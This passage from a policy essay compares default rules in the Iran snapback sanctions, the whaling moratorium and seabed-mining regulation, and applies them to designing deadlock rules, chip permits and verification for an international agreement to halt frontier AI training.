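The two sides have continued to dispute enforcement. In September 2025 Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council, noted analysts' warnings that China and Russia might challenge the revival of the sanctions committee and its panel of experts. By September 2026 the committee still had no chair and could not work, and China and Russia had rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat proposed in April (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN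 monitoring of Iran* (2026)).

In March 2026, Russia and China objected to holding a meeting on the subject. The Council voted 11 to 2, with two abstentions, to go ahead, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. On 17 September, an American draft resolution to extend the experts' mandate for a year failed with the same vote count, because permanent members can veto a resolution but not a procedural decision such as holding a meeting.

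The experts' mandate was due to run out on 26 September, and none had ever started work (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)). Britain insists the sanctions still bind every UN member. France said it would study how to enforce them, and one option is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one Western states and their partners set up for North Korea after Russia ended UN monitoring there in 2024 (The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)). Without the panel, it is hard to tell how many states obey the sanctions. Britain accuses Russia of helping Iran evade them.

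Snapback reversed the default for only one decision. Choosing a chair, approving experts and renewing their mandate still needed agreement or a resolution without a veto, so deadlock on those decisions favoured the states that had lost the main vote. The United States exploited the same kind of gap when it blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. An AI agreement might halt a training run automatically but still need every state's consent to appoint the inspectors who verify the halt.

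Sanctions can also work without the target's cooperation, because other states apply them at their own ports and banks, but a halt has to take effect inside the home state's data centres. If the home state denied that the default had ever applied, as Iran did, other members could cut off its chips or trade, but they could not stop the training run by voting.

### Whaling

The International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 convention, can change catch limits only with three-quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The decision also committed the Commission to assess whale stocks comprehensively by 1990 and to consider other limits. But the zero limits had no end date, so the halt would continue until a three-quarters majority agreed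 on different limits.

Whaling states have never won enough votes to lift the moratorium on commercial whaling. In June 2006 they and their allies won a vote of 33 to 32 on a resolution that called the moratorium "no longer necessary", but lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes (Herro, *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*). In 2018 a Japanese proposal to end the ban needed 51 votes and lost by 27 to 41 (Earth Island Institute, *IWC rejects Japan's push for commercial whaling*). Because the states that wanted to hunt had to gather the votes, every year without an agreement favored the opponents of whaling.

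The members had presented the whaling halt as a chance to learn more. In 1994 the Commission accepted a method for calculating safe catches but never put it into practice, partly because members could not agree on how to inspect whaling ships. By then, some governments opposed commercial whaling on principle, so no count of whales could have changed their votes. After an AI halt, some members could likewise come to oppose frontier training altogether, and then even excellent test results would not persuade them to lift the halt.

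The whaling convention lets a member opt out of a new limit, such as the moratorium, by objecting within 90 days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, and it took effect for everyone else on 3 February 1983, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule*. Peru withdrew its objection that July. Japan withdrew its objections in stages from 1987 to 1988, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway and Russia never withdrew theirs, so the moratorium does not bind them. Iceland did not object, but left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that some members dispute.

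After withdrawing its objections, Japan went on hunting under permits for scientific research, which the convention also allows. In 2016, when Japan was taking some 300 whales a year, the Commission resolved that such hunts should need its approval. The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* noted that the Commission could not enforce this. After its defeat in 2018, Japan announced it would leave. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019 and gave up its Antarctic hunt.

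The Animal Welfare Institute (2018), which campaigns against whaling, counted 38,539 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986. This is about 1,200 a year, compared with tens of thousands a year at the industry's height in the 1960s. Most members obeyed the moratorium, but many stocks had already collapsed before it and demand for whale products had shrunk, so the ban probably explains only part of the fall.

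That kind of partial compliance would be much less useful for AI. When Norway opts out of a whaling ban, whales elsewhere are still safer. The United States and China would be the first to object to a training halt, and if they opted out, it would cover hardly any frontier runs.

### Deep-sea mining

Parts of the deep seabed hold nodules rich in cobalt and manganese. Outside national waters, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts mining under the control of the International Seabed Authority. The Authority has to adopt rules before mining can begin in the ordinary way, and its 36-member Council must agree on them by consensus, so a state that opposes mining can delay it by prolonging the talks.

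A 1994 agreement limited this kind of delay with a two-year rule. If a company from a member state intends to apply for a mining licence, that state can demand that the Council complete the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the application based on the convention's general principles.

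Nauru, a small Pacific state, invoked the rule in June 2021, with effect from 9 July. It did so for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with no rules adopted.

By then, members had spent months arguing about what the default meant. Nauru (2023) maintained that the Council had a duty to consider and provisionally approve a pending application that met the criteria, and had no right to postpone it. The International Seabed Authority's *Co-Facilitators’ Briefing Note to the Council on the informal intersessional dialogue* (2023) reported that participants broadly agreed that approval was not automatic, because to "consider" an application meant judging it. They disagreed about whether the Council could postpone that judgement. Some thought it could wait until the rules were ready, and a few argued that it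 might have to refuse an application if there were no rules to protect the marine environment.

Nauru had treated the default as nearly a right to mine, but in March 2023 the Council adopted the weaker reading. It accepted an obligation to consider an application but claimed the capacity to decide whether to approve it (International Seabed Authority, 2023). On 21 July, 12 days after the deadline, the Council repeated that commercial mining should not take place without rules. It also promised to keep discussing what the two-year rule meant if anyone applied (International Seabed Authority, 2023).

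The 1994 agreement contains another default, which favours mining more strongly. The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, reviews each proposed plan. If it recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its chambers, which are groups of states with similar interests. Three of the chambers have only four members, so two states in one of them could prevent a rejection by voting for the plan. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

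An opponent of mining who stalled at that stage would therefore lose. The best time to stop the plan was before the experts made a recommendation, and several delegations tried to act at that point by proposing that the Council instruct the experts not to recommend approval until the rules existed. The March decision did not go that far, but it emphasised that the experts did not have to recommend anything. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the experts set the agenda, and the Council tried to influence them before they could use that power.

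NORI did not immediately apply under the default. In August 2023 it still preferred to wait until the rules were complete, but it reserved the right to apply without them (RNZ, 2023). The Council set a new target of 2025 for completing the rules (Mining Weekly, *Deep sea mining authority targets 2025 for regulations*, 2023), which it also missed.

Instead, The Metals Company turned to the United States, which has never joined the Law of the Sea convention. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. On 21 January 2026 the US government published a rule that lets a company apply for exploration and mining at the same time, and the firm's American subsidiary applied the next day. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the application covers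 about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific and partly overlaps with the company's exploration contracts under the Authority. The firm expects permitting to be complete by the end of March 2027.

The American route had some effect on the talks in Jamaica, where the Authority meets. In March 2026 its secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said she wanted the rules finished by the end of the year. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* attributed this partly to Trump's push for mining outside the international system, and quoted a campaigner who counted more than 30 unresolved disagreements in the draft. The March session approved no mining (A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026)), and the annual session ended in the summer without agreed rules. More than 45 countries now support a moratorium (blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026)).

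The Authority has also opened an inquiry into whether contractors, including NORI, broke their obligations. NORI and a sister company sponsored by Tonga sued the Authority in response. On 18 July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the convention's tribunal in Hamburg, issued its first orders on interim measures but did not decide who was right (EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026)). Five years after Nauru invoked the two-year rule, no court has ruled on what it requires.

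For most of that time, opponents of mining benefited from delay, although the rule was supposed to prevent that. They did not have to prove Nauru wrong, because mining would have been hard to finance under an approval that half the members considered unlawful. Uncertainty was therefore nearly as good for them as a refusal. But it also made the American route more attractive to The Metals Company. The company might have taken that route anyway. If mining begins under it, the Authority's members will have lost control of the mining they were arguing about.

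### When states dispute the default itself

The losing states in these cases rarely said openly that they would break a rule. Russia argued that nobody had validly triggered snapback. Norway used its right to object, and Japan left the Commission. Members of the seabed Council said "provisionally approve" meant something less than approval. Legal arguments like these make it easier for a government to ignore a default and for its friends to support it. Drafters should therefore work out what a state would say to avoid the default.

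Suppose an AI agreement requires a training run to halt if its council deadlocks, and the testers flag a run in a member state. The council deadlocks on day 30. The home state then says the testers used a benchmark that was not on the agreed list, so the clock never started and there was no deadlock. Three members accept this and four do not. The council cannot settle the question, because its members would split the same way on whether a deadlock had occurred. The home state keeps training while the others consider what to do.

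Most of this risk disappears if the agreement names one person, such as the head of the technical body, to certify that the clock has started and later that the default has taken effect. The certificate should stay valid unless a court overturns it, and the run should stay halted while the court decides. Under a continue-by-default rule, the same person could certify that the run may proceed, so that rivals could not claim it was illegal after the council had failed to stop it. A certificate would not persuade a state determined to continue, but that state would have to break the rule openly.

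The ambiguity may also have been needed to get some states to sign. Negotiators in 1994 could write "consider and provisionally approve" partly because each side could read it in its own way. This is a good reason to be vague about minor questions, but a default that means different things to different members will fail as soon as one of them needs it.

Outside pressure mattered at least as much as treaty wording. Japan gave up its whaling objections when it risked losing American fishing grounds. Most states ignored the American attempt to snap back UN sanctions on Iran in 2020, when Washington had little support, but many more accepted the later European attempt. An AI halt would be most likely to hold if many states, including some allies of the home state, had publicly supported it before the deadline.

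| Rule | Who had to gather votes | Who gained from delay | What happened | Did states obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Opponents of the inspection, 31 of 41 | The accuser, since inspectors do not wait | No known request | Not tested |
| Test-ban inspection | The accuser, 30 of 51 | The accused | Treaty not in force | Not tested |
| Iran sanctions | Supporters of sanctions relief, nine of 15 without a veto | Iran until the notification, then the European states | Relief got four votes and the sanctions returned | Western states did; Russia, China and Iran denied that the sanctions were back |
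| Whaling moratorium | Whaling states, three-quarters of votes cast | Opponents of whaling | Still in force | Most did; Norway, Iceland and Japan kept hunting |
| Seabed mining deadline | Supporters of mining rules, by consensus | Opponents of mining | No rules, and the company applied to the United States | Members disputed what the default required; no application tested it |

In the disputes over Iran, whaling and seabed mining, the side that did not have to gather votes got most of what it wanted on paper. The sanctions on Iran are back, the whaling moratorium remains, and nobody has an international licence to mine the seabed. The two-year rule favoured mining applicants, but the opponents of mining prevailed because the Council read the rule narrowly and no company applied under it. In each dispute, at least one determined state still had a way around the outcome.

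### How far the comparison goes

These are only five rules in four fields, and two of the rules have never been used. Famous defaults are also mostly disputed ones. Many other treaty defaults take effect unnoticed every year, so these cases probably exaggerate how often states resist a default.

The subjects of these treaties also change much more slowly than AI. The Seabed Authority has spent five years on the consequences of Nauru's request, and the nodules are still on the ocean floor. Whale stocks take decades to recover. By Finke's figure, American models are about seven months ahead, so a five-year dispute over a training run would outlast several generations of models, and an interpretation of the default in year three would be useless. Iran is the closest comparison because snapback had a 30-day deadline. But UN inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium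 since Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, and the return of sanctions did not give them access.

States chose these rules knowing what they could tolerate. Russia and China accepted snapback in the Iran nuclear deal, but the deal would expire after ten years and the sanctions were not aimed at them. The states most afraid of inspections got a higher threshold for approving them in the test-ban treaty, and several of those with most to lose have not ratified it. Whaling states could object to the moratorium before it bound them. If states complied mainly because they had chosen rules they could tolerate, imposing a stricter default on less willing states would produce less compliance than these cases suggest.

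None of the defaults stopped a major power's strategic programme. The Soviet Union opted out of the whaling ban even though whaling mattered little to its security, and the United States never joined the seabed system. Halting a frontier training run in California or Beijing would require more of a major power than any of these treaties did.

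## Can the default be temporary or partial?

A government that would never accept an open-ended halt might accept one that ends after a month. The short halt delays training less, and it leaves the government in a better position at the next vote, because the other side has to gather votes to extend it. Under an open-ended halt, the developer's side has to gather votes to resume, as whaling states have had to since the 1980s.

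### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

In the Oregon school votes, the law set the default and no vote could change it. Most legislation, by contrast, stays in force until legislators agree to replace it. Each decision sets the default for the next one, and they vote with that in mind.

*Polarization and policy change in pluralistic institutions*, a research summary from UC3M, a university in Madrid, gives an example from taxation. In a fiscal crisis, conservatives may veto a tax rise that they know would help, because they expect liberals to block a tax cut once the crisis is over. A government might likewise vote against a month's halt that it thought sensible if it expected its rivals to keep the halt in place after the month was up.

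Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, calculated how strong this effect can be. In their model, two players choose between two policies in each of an endless series of periods. Circumstances and each player's preferences change at random. The previous period's policy stays in place unless both players vote to change it.

In one of their numerical examples, both players prefer the same policy on average, one clearly and the other only slightly. Suppose that policy is training and the alternative is a halt. The two governments' preferences differ in 34% of periods, but their votes differ in 77%. The figures imply that the government keener on training prefers a halt in about 16% of periods but votes for one in only about 1%. The more cautious government prefers training in about half of periods but votes for it in only about a fifth.

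The default matters only when the two governments disagree, and in those periods the keen one always wants training and the cautious one always wants a halt. Each therefore defends the policy it would want in a dispute, even when the present evidence points the other way. This makes disputes more common, so the default matters more and both governments have reason to be even more stubborn. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) found that under certain conditions players with arbitrarily similar preferences never reach an agreement, provided they care enough about the future.

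In Dziuda and Loeper's model, fixing the default in advance removes the problem. If policy returns to the same default every period, regardless of the last decision, neither player has a future default to protect, so both vote on the present evidence. Dziuda and Loeper therefore support sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The default may also vary with circumstances, as long as it does not depend on how members voted. For a training council, a deadlock could mean a halt if testers had flagged the run and continued training if they had cleared it.

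Simple majority voting also removes the distortion, because one pivotal member then gets her way whenever she wants a change. Councils with a higher threshold should be wary of making a halt easier to start than to lift, since this might lead to fewer precautionary halts. In the many-player version of the model, favouring a policy in this way can lead members to adopt it less often, because those who dislike it resist harder.

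The model assumes that today's policy does not affect what players want later. A real halt would give testers time to learn more and might help a lagging state catch up, so the percentages are not a forecast for an AI council. But governments would still have the same reason to refuse a useful halt.

Lasting defaults sometimes do better than temporary ones. *Mandatory Versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models two parties that divide a fixed budget each period between a public good and payments to their own side. Spending on the public good was higher when it stayed in force until changed than when the parties had to approve it each time. Both parties could also expect to be better off if they were patient, were not too far apart and often took turns in power. Washington and Beijing do not fit these conditions well on halts, since the United States expects to stay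 ahead. The conditions may fit inspectors and testing better, because both sides would need them whoever was ahead. An agreement could therefore keep a permanent technical staff while making its halts temporary.

A chair's power to reopen a decision also changes how members vote. In an example from *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010), a chair and two other members divide ten dollars by majority vote. The default gives the chair 3, the second member 3 and the third member 4. If the chair can make only one proposal, she proposes 7 for herself, 3 for the second member and nothing for the third. The second member accepts because 3 is no worse than the default.

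If the chair will probably be able to propose again, the second member refuses. Once the third member had nothing, he would have no reason to oppose giving the chair all ten dollars, and the second member would lose her 3 as well. The result is 4, 3 and 3, because the other two members protect each other's share of the next default. The chair would do better if she could promise never to reopen the matter.

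Ali and colleagues found that extra rounds strengthen the chair, but in their model everyone knows which round is the last. In Diermeier and Fong's model, another round may always follow. An ambitious chair would therefore do better with a single renewal meeting and a fixed number of proposals than with a standing right to reconsider. But Diermeier and Fong's result depends on members dividing something in whole units, such as dollars, which a council may not be doing.

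### Finke's five-year term

Finke thinks earlier proposals have neglected how an agreement to cap the computing used for training should end. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could agree to extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

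He also gives no separate rule for parties that deadlock over the extension, but the five-year term would then run out, leaving training without limits.

The organisation would be like Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent, except that only some of the voters would fear the default. A cautious state would accept very loose conditions to avoid having none, while a state that wanted to train freely could reject every proposal and wait. If every party had to agree, the conditions would be close to what the most permissive party wanted, as on the five-member council with a default of 0. Finke mentions a variation in which only some of the parties need to consent, which would weaken this effect.

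He also warns that if developers are confident the agreement will lapse on a known date, they can spend the time before then preparing to expand, perhaps by building data centres. Governments might then have to extend the limits to cover these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Lobbyists would also know when to press for an end to the agreement.

The jump at expiry could be large. If efficiency triples each year, the rate cited in MIRI's draft, then after five years a training run at the cap would achieve what had taken 243 times as much computing at the start. Once the cap expired, developers would also add the chips it had kept them from using.

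Two older arms treaties in his survey ended in different ways. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that the parties could extend by up to five years, so either could let it lapse by not agreeing to an extension. They extended it just before it was due to run out in 2021, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, instead continued until a party gave two years' notice, as Japan eventually did.

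Finke would also let a party withdraw on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events, so a state determined to leave could do so in four months. He would omit this clause if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### Halts that end sooner or cover less

The simplest compromise is a short halt that lapses unless the council renews it, like the 30-day emergency limits in MIRI's draft. Members can approve a precaution without giving the other side a permanent default, and the developer loses little if the alarm was false. But the home state can delay testing until the halt lapses. If the halt lasts 30 days and a second test takes 28, a three-day delay is enough. It would be safer to end the halt a set number of days after the testers report. A new halt should also require new evidence, or rivals could seek one repeatedly on the same grounds.

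Temporary measures can also outlast their purpose. In 1978, Britain introduced a temporary formula for adjusting public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2016, *Dynamics of Policymaking*), and governments have used it ever since.

A cap at the current scale would let developers keep training, as long as no run used more computing power than the largest so far. It would burden them much less than a full halt, but it would leave little time to react if somebody cheated. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing models already speed up work on their successors. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability should therefore take less time than going from 60% to 80%. The later governments adopt such a cap, the less warning it would give them.

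A cap might also reduce support for anything stricter. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, someone who wants a large change may do better to ask for little now if she expects a friendlier veto holder later, because that veto holder will accept a bigger change if he dislikes the existing policy. In 2009 one American environmental coalition opposed a climate bill partly because it feared the public would think the problem was solved. Opponents of change can use the same reasoning, as a British Conservative government arguably did in 1867 when it extended the vote to working-class men and so delayed further reform for nearly 20 years. Governments that want no halt might propose a cap for this reason.

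Pausing only the disputed run is less disruptive than halting everyone, but it gives rivals a reason to seek these pauses and the owner a reason to resume the work under another name. The pause would need to cover at least every run started from the same checkpoints.

Inspectors would also have to check what the developer did with its other chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that these checks work only on chips that inspectors already monitor. A developer could continue its research on a small secret cluster, then apply the results on its large one after the pause. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to send American and Chinese inspectors into AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs and code. The article argues that these inspectors could probably verify detailed limits,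 such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. Each government would have to let the other's inspectors see a great deal of its companies' work.

The default can also change between stages, as it does in the test-ban treaty's inspections. This makes sense because starting a short halt and prolonging it carry different risks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a staged approach for American law. Companies would have to stop improving frontier models, for instance by using all their computing power for inference (running finished models), until the government had rules that allowed training to resume. Opponents of training could then prolong the pause by keeping the government from finishing the rules, much as opponents of seabed mining did.

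### An official who decides

An agreement could also name an official or a panel to decide after a deadlock. The ruling that members expect would then become the default. If they all knew the ruling would be a halt, they would bargain as they would under halt-by-default.

Suppose instead that the official is equally likely to choose a strictness of 0 or 10 for the five-member council. Every member then expects to end up five steps from its ideal on average, so it accepts any proposal within five steps. Member 1 accepts anything up to 6, and member 9 accepts anything down to 4. Under unanimity, a strict chair gets 6 and a lenient chair gets 4. Both would get 2 with a default of 0, and 8 with a default of 10. An unpredictable official therefore moves the outcome closer to the middle when each member has a veto. If three votes are enough, she does not restrain the chair. A strict chair gets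 8 and a lenient chair gets 2, as they would under either extreme default.

States would try to influence who the official was. Choosing the official by lot from a list agreed in advance would help, but a state could block appointments to the list, as the United States has done with the WTO's Appellate Body.

Finke also thinks governments would be less likely to join if experts made the decision. Governments might be more or less cautious than the experts, or care more about unemployment than about rogue AI, and they would see a binding ruling as a limit on their sovereignty. He would therefore have the new organisation propose the conditions and let the states decide.

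### Chips that need permission

All these defaults depend on the home state carrying them out, unless the hardware does it. Manufacturers could make chips that run large training jobs only with a current digital permit. The permit might last 30 days, after which the chip would stop or accept only small jobs until it received a new one. If each permit needed the approval of five of the seven council members, a deadlock would halt the run by default when the current permit expired, without anybody ordering it.

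In Finke's scenario, states hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and each can halt development by withholding its key. In the 100-point example, a leading state that could leave and keep training got 65 points even under halt-by-default. If its chips stopped when it left, the split would be 50/50.

Each key holder could also extort the others. A state could withhold its key over a trade dispute, and if the permits covered all uses of the chips, hospitals and banks might lose services too. Requiring fewer signatures would make extortion harder, but it would also make halts rarer. The drafters would still have to choose a voting rule when they set the number of signatures required.

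*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists shutting off chips and monitoring their workloads among possible ways to enforce a halt. Finke hopes for such controls but assumes that states will not have them. Nobody has shown that a shutoff mechanism would work against a government that owns the chips and can take them apart.

A cruder method would slow the connections between chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests replacing cables that carry about 400 gigabytes a second between server racks with ones that carry about 100 megabytes a second. Large training runs need chips to exchange data constantly, but a finished model can produce text over much slower links.

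### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a change in chip production that would make a halt last about ten years. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, factories would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict operations that training requires. As these replaced the older chips, the world would gradually lose the ability to train new frontier models.

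The plan relies on how few companies make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that three firms produce all the high-bandwidth memory the chips need and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. It concludes that halting production is feasible and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Cheating with existing chips would take a great many of them. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author of the paper, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

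The chips already in use are the pause's weakest point. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold. Fithian, Barry Eichengreen and Wesley Holliday acknowledged in Mint that the pause might fail without a complete enough census of existing chips. They also warned that Washington and Beijing might lack the patience to sustain it, and that the developers of approved models could become monopolists. Cheating might get easier as training became more efficient. Tools for verifying that existing chips are not being used for training are still in development.

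Chips similar to the new ones exist on a small scale. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* describes chips with a single model built permanently into them. Analysts doubted that many companies would want them, because customers would have to replace the hardware to change the model. Eichengreen and his co-authors expect such chips to become more attractive during a pause, when new frontier models would appear less often.

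Even if every council member agreed that the danger had passed, such a pause could not end until factories started making training chips again. A deadlock could therefore not restart the race, but a false alarm might hold up training for years. Governments deciding whether to join would be choosing the default for about a decade, the kind of commitment that makes Dziuda and Loeper's players most reluctant. The working paper assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is doing so, so it is of little use to governments that disagree about whether there is any danger.

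### One rule from allegation to outcome

Several of these devices can be combined. In an invented example, not taken from any draft agreement, a council of seven needs five votes for any decision, and on 1 March 2028 a member alleges that an American training run has reached the trigger.

| Date | What happens | What applies without five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The accuser files its evidence, and the developer has five days to give the testers its latest checkpoint. A refusal counts as a flag. | Training continues, and inspectors store every checkpoint |
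| 15 March | The testers flag the run. | The run pauses, along with any run that starts from its checkpoints |
| 14 April | The council votes four to three for a finding and deadlocks. | The pause continues until a second team has tested the run |
| 14 May | The second team also flags the run. | The pause continues, and no other member may train beyond the paused run's scale |
| 28 May | The council deadlocks again. | An official drawn by lot decides within 14 days |
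| 11 June | The official orders a halt until 15 September. She could have let training resume under inspection. | Her order stands |
| 15 September | The developer has added safeguards, and a third test clears the run. | Training resumes, and the cap on other members ends |

If the first team had cleared the run, the case would have ended on 15 March. If the second team had cleared it, training would have resumed in May without a vote. If the run had failed the third test, the halt would have continued for 90 days at a time until the run passed. After each test, the default depends on the result, not on an earlier vote.

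The earlier illustrative test, which catches 80% of dangerous runs and flags 10% of safe ones, can be used to estimate the effects of errors. Suppose that 1,000 runs go through the procedure, 50 of them dangerous, and that the council always deadlocks and the official always halts. Of the 950 safe runs, 95 pause for two months, and nine or ten of those stay halted until mid-September. The average delay across all safe runs is about a week. A run that fails both tests has a 77% chance of being dangerous, so halting it is right even if missing a dangerous run is only a third as bad as halting a safe one.

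The procedure misses more dangerous runs than a single test would. Of the 50 dangerous runs, ten pass the first test and eight more pass the second, so 18 continue. Drafters who consider a missed danger especially harmful could require inspection of any run that failed either test. The second test must also be independent. If both teams used the same tasks and shared a blind spot, a second flag would add no information, and the chance of danger would still be about 30%.

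Neither side would gain much by stalling. The home state would like the first test to take longer, but it has only five days to hand over the checkpoint. A developer with less than two weeks of training left could still finish the run, so the pause would also have to cover use of the finished model. After the first flag, rivals would like the pause to last longer, but a clean test ends it even if they object. Both sides would therefore try to influence the testers, and a state that controlled the choice of the second team could nearly decide the case.

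The rule would move some bargaining power from the leading state to the lagging one. When the council deadlocks in April, the halt has about a 69% chance of lasting two months and a 31% chance of lasting six, if the official always halts. On average, the leader would lose 3.2 months of its seven-month lead. By the earlier arithmetic, its share of a deal would fall from 70 points to about 61, roughly as it would with a fixed 90-day halt. The cap from 14 May stops anyone from overtaking the paused run, but a lagging state can still catch up with it.

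If one dispute in ten ended in deadlock, the leader could expect at least 57 points from joining, even if each deadlock left it with only 20. That is more than the 50 it has without an agreement or the 47 it would get by joining under plain halt-by-default. It would still get 68 under continue-by-default, so it would probably ask for something in return, such as a right to have any foreign run tested on the same terms.
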